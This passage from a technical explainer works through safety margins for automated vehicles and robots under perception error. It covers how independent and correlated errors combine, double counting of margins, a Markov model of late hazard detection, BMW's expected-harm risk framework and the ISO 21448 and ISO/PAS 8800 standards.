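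A robot simulation in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) shows both problems. A neural network estimated the direction from one robot to another from camera images, and its errors grew towards the edge of the camera's view. An error limit calibrated in the easy region was too small near the edge, and the robot violated its safety constraints. A limit calibrated in the difficult region was so large that the controller often could not find any permitted action. The study's method therefore uses an error limit that grows towards the edge.

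*VLM-CASE* (2026) applies the same principle to cars. It adds a separate term to the RSS distance for poor visibility:

extra distance = (d₀ + τv) · (1 − o)^α,

where o runs from 0 (nothing visible ahead) to 1 (perfect visibility), and α is at most 1. With invented values of d₀ = 5 m, τ = 0.5 s and α = 0.5, a car at 30 m/s adds 2 m when o is 0.99 and 10 m when it is 0.75. The shape seems sensible, but the formula does not include an error distribution. Engineers would have to measure perception errors at each level of visibility to find out how often 10 m is too short.

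Engineers can also start from the margin and calculate how much perception error it allows. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) describes a method that adds a stated perception error to the model of an existing controller and finds the largest error the controller tolerates. In the stopping example, if the car has 15 m to spare, the range error can have a standard deviation of about 4 m while keeping the probability of using up that margin to 1 in 10,000.

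### Adding up several errors

Suppose a car's range measurement, its measurement of its own speed and its brake response each add an independent, normally distributed error to the required distance, with a standard deviation of 2 m. There are two common ways to combine these errors.

Adding the worst cases gives 3 × 7.44 = 22.3 m. Adding the variances gives a combined standard deviation of √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.46 m, and 3.72 times this is 12.9 m.

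If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a 12.9 m margin gives the intended 1-in-10,000 chance of a shortfall. The 22.3 m margin would then be too short only about once in 17 billion stops, so it is far more cautious than the target requires.

However, the smaller margin of 12.9 m depends on the errors being uncorrelated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the car needs 16.3 m, and 12.9 m is too short about once in 600 stops. Rain could easily cause such a correlation, because it obscures the camera and affects the brakes at the same time. The standard deviations must also come from the conditions in which the car drives, and each error must be close to normally distributed, even for rare values.

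Adding variances is also wrong for a constant bias. If a lidar always reads 1 m too far, the car has 1 m less room than measured at every stop, so the engineers should correct the reading or add the full metre to the 12.9 m. If they know only an upper limit on an error, they should add that full limit.

When nobody knows how the errors depend on each other, adding their worst cases is the better choice, but it doesn't quite guarantee 1 in 10,000. The total can exceed 22.3 m only if at least one error exceeds 7.4 m. Each error does so with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the probability that the total exceeds 22.3 m is at most 3 in 10,000, whatever the dependence. A margin of 23.9 m would lower this limit to 1 in 10,000. PURSS effectively adds worst cases too, because its ranges combine the shortest possible gap with the lowest possible speed of the car ahead.

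### Borrowing a margin that is already in use

The 105 m may look generous. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the conservatism of RSS distances mainly to the formula, which allows for the rear car to keep moving or even accelerate during its response time and assumes weak braking. On a dry road with new brakes, the car in the stopping example might brake at 8 m/s² and stop almost 19 m sooner. An engineer could easily decide that these 19 m also cover the range error and leave out the 7.4 m.

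This works on a dry road, but on a wet road or with worn brakes the car needs the full 75 m to brake, which leaves no margin for the range error. About half of the stops that begin at a measured 105 m will then be too late, and tests on dry roads would never reveal this. If 10% of stops from a measured 105 m happen in these conditions, the overall chance of a shortfall is about 5%, or 500 times the target.

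Grip can change during a stop, which *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a 2019 analysis of RSS, identifies as an especially difficult case. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² for the first 30 m and then reaches a slippery stretch where it manages only 4 m/s², the braking distance grows from 75 m to 97.5 m. Engineers can use the same margin for braking variation and perception error only if they know how the two vary together and have calculated the chance that their combined effect exceeds the margin.

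The opposite mistake is to count an error twice. Suppose the perception team subtracts 7.4 m from every measured gap to be safe, and the planning team adds 7.4 m to the required gap for the same reason. The table shows the effect when the car in the RSS example measures a gap of 70 m.

| Allowance for range error | Measured gap required | Response at 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 m | Keeps following |
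| Counted once | 67.5 m | Keeps following |
| Counted twice | 75.0 m | Brakes |

Under RSS, the car in the last row has to brake at 6 m/s² or harder after its response time, for as long as it calculates that the gap is too short. The driver behind will not expect that. Teams can also count late detection twice if one of them lengthens the response time by half a second and another adds 15 m to the distance. *VLM-CASE* avoids one form of double counting by including grip only in the braking term and visibility only in the extra distance.

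Even without double counting, too much caution can make a car hard to use. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* warns that allowing for worst-case variability may greatly restrict what the car can do, and Czarnecki notes that a car following RSS already drives more conservatively than people do, for example when merging.

### From late detection to accidents

A shortfall does not always end in a collision, because the car ahead may speed up again or brake only gently. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models the steps from a road hazard to an accident.

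In the Markov model by Popov and colleagues, the car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving above or below 15 m/s, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They estimated the rates at which the car moves between these states from recordings of human drivers at up to 80 km/h. When a hazard appears, the system detects it either at once or after a random delay. Above 15 m/s, the delay averages 0.8 s between intersections and 1.6 s at intersections. An accident above 15 m/s counts as serious.

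The table shows some results for 9,100 hours of driving, which is slightly more than a year without a break.

| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |
| Planning fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ while braking | 0.012 | 0.02 |

In the first two rows, planning is perfect as long as detection is immediate, and the system eventually detects every hazard. In the last row, perception is perfect. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on planning and very little on the length of the detection delay.

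Their assumptions largely determine this conclusion. The planning figure is a rate over time and the perception figure is a probability per hazard, so comparing 10⁻⁵ with 1 in 1,000 means little. The results also suggest that the failure rates are per hour, like the other rates in the model. The highest accident rate in the study of late detection is 10⁻³. If this is per hour, a hazard that lasts five seconds after a late detection leads to an accident in only about 1 in 700,000 cases.

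This is very optimistic. In the stopping example, a half-second delay without a margin led to a collision at 48 km/h. Most braking in traffic is much gentler, so most late detections will be harmless, but the recordings of human drivers do not show how many. Popov and colleagues say that such rates may be impossible to measure accurately, so they tried several values.

The hazard-rate formula from the first section shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose the car meets 100 hazards an hour and overlooks 1 in 10,000 of them, and 1 in 100 of the overlooked hazards leads to an accident. The car then has 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁵ that Popov and colleagues give for matching an average German driver.

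The model's transition rates also look doubtful. The recordings contain 3,111 changes of state from fast driving at an intersection, and only 2 of them are to fast braking at the intersection. If the transitions compete as the appendix describes, the model would choose that change 25% of the time with the printed rates (author's own calculation). The accident probabilities are therefore better treated as an illustration of the method than as estimates.

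The delays can still help set a physical margin. If perception initially overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 and the delay follows the model's exponential distribution with a mean of 0.8 s, the delay exceeds 1.84 s for 1 hazard in 10,000. At 20 m/s, a margin that covers all but those hazards must be 37 m longer. If perception initially overlooked only 1 hazard in 10,000, meeting the same target would take no extra distance. Better detection is preferable here because few drivers would leave 37 m of road unused.

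The model leaves out weather as a shared cause, although Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a hazardous environment may also be difficult to perceive. In his keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) recommended separate accident probabilities for different driving conditions and warned that deliberately conservative models tend to have side effects. In his example, such a model was slightly too optimistic after 500 miles without an accident, and too pessimistic to be useful after two accidents in the same distance.

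### BMW's framework: risk as expected harm

Werling and colleagues define risk as expected harm, so a gentle bump caused by late braking counts for less than a collision at 48 km/h. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, the stopping distance is 40 m instead of 105 m under the assumptions used above. They think restricting the product in this way is usually the most effective measure.

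For a short event, such as another car cutting in, they calculate

injuries per hour = events per hour × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury).

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose a car cuts in sharply once per 1,000 hours, the system brakes late in 1 of every 1,000 cut-ins, 10% of the late responses end in a collision, and 5% of the collisions cause a severe injury. Multiplying these figures gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ severe injuries per hour. Longer delays raise both the chance of a collision and the chance of injury, so Werling and colleagues warn against treating such probabilities as unrelated when they share a cause.

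The rate of severe and fatal injuries, summed over all scenarios, has to be lower than the rate for human drivers by a chosen safety factor, which is called a positive risk balance. In an example with invented statistics, human drivers cause 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a safety factor of 3, the system would have to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the cutting-in scenario would be allotted a tenth of that. The sum also includes injuries from unnecessary hard braking, so an excessive margin adds risk too.

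Another of their examples shows how to include late detection. Three sensors of different types look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. A sensor fails if it misses the pedestrian or detects them too late for a full stop. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. Laplace's rule from the street-scene case gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

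The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. As with the freight train's detectors, even rare shared failures matter. If fog blinded two sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be ten times higher.

For the actual assessment, they simulate many scenarios, drawing weather, traffic and sensor errors from measured distributions that can depend on each other. This is better than relying on either formula's result (22.3 m or 12.9 m), provided that the data include the rare combinations. A sensitivity analysis then shows whether the developers should improve the system, which reduces aleatory uncertainty, or collect more data, which reduces epistemic uncertainty.

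### What the automotive standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a camera cannot see far enough in rain. As Werling and colleagues read it, developers should examine the scenarios in which perception or decision-making may fall short, improve the system repeatedly, and keep monitoring it after release. For cars that drive without constant supervision, the standard also suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets that engineers can verify for each component. They find it vague about how to do this, and note that it only mentions stochastic simulation and sensitivity analysis.

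ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the existing standards to machine learning and puts more weight on data and tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that the safety requirements have already been broken down into target error rates for the learned component. The developer of the braking system in this section would therefore have to derive the 1-in-10,000 chance of a shortfall from an acceptable accident rate. The developer would also need its own evidence to justify the 2 m standard deviation and the choice between 12.9 m and 22.3 m.
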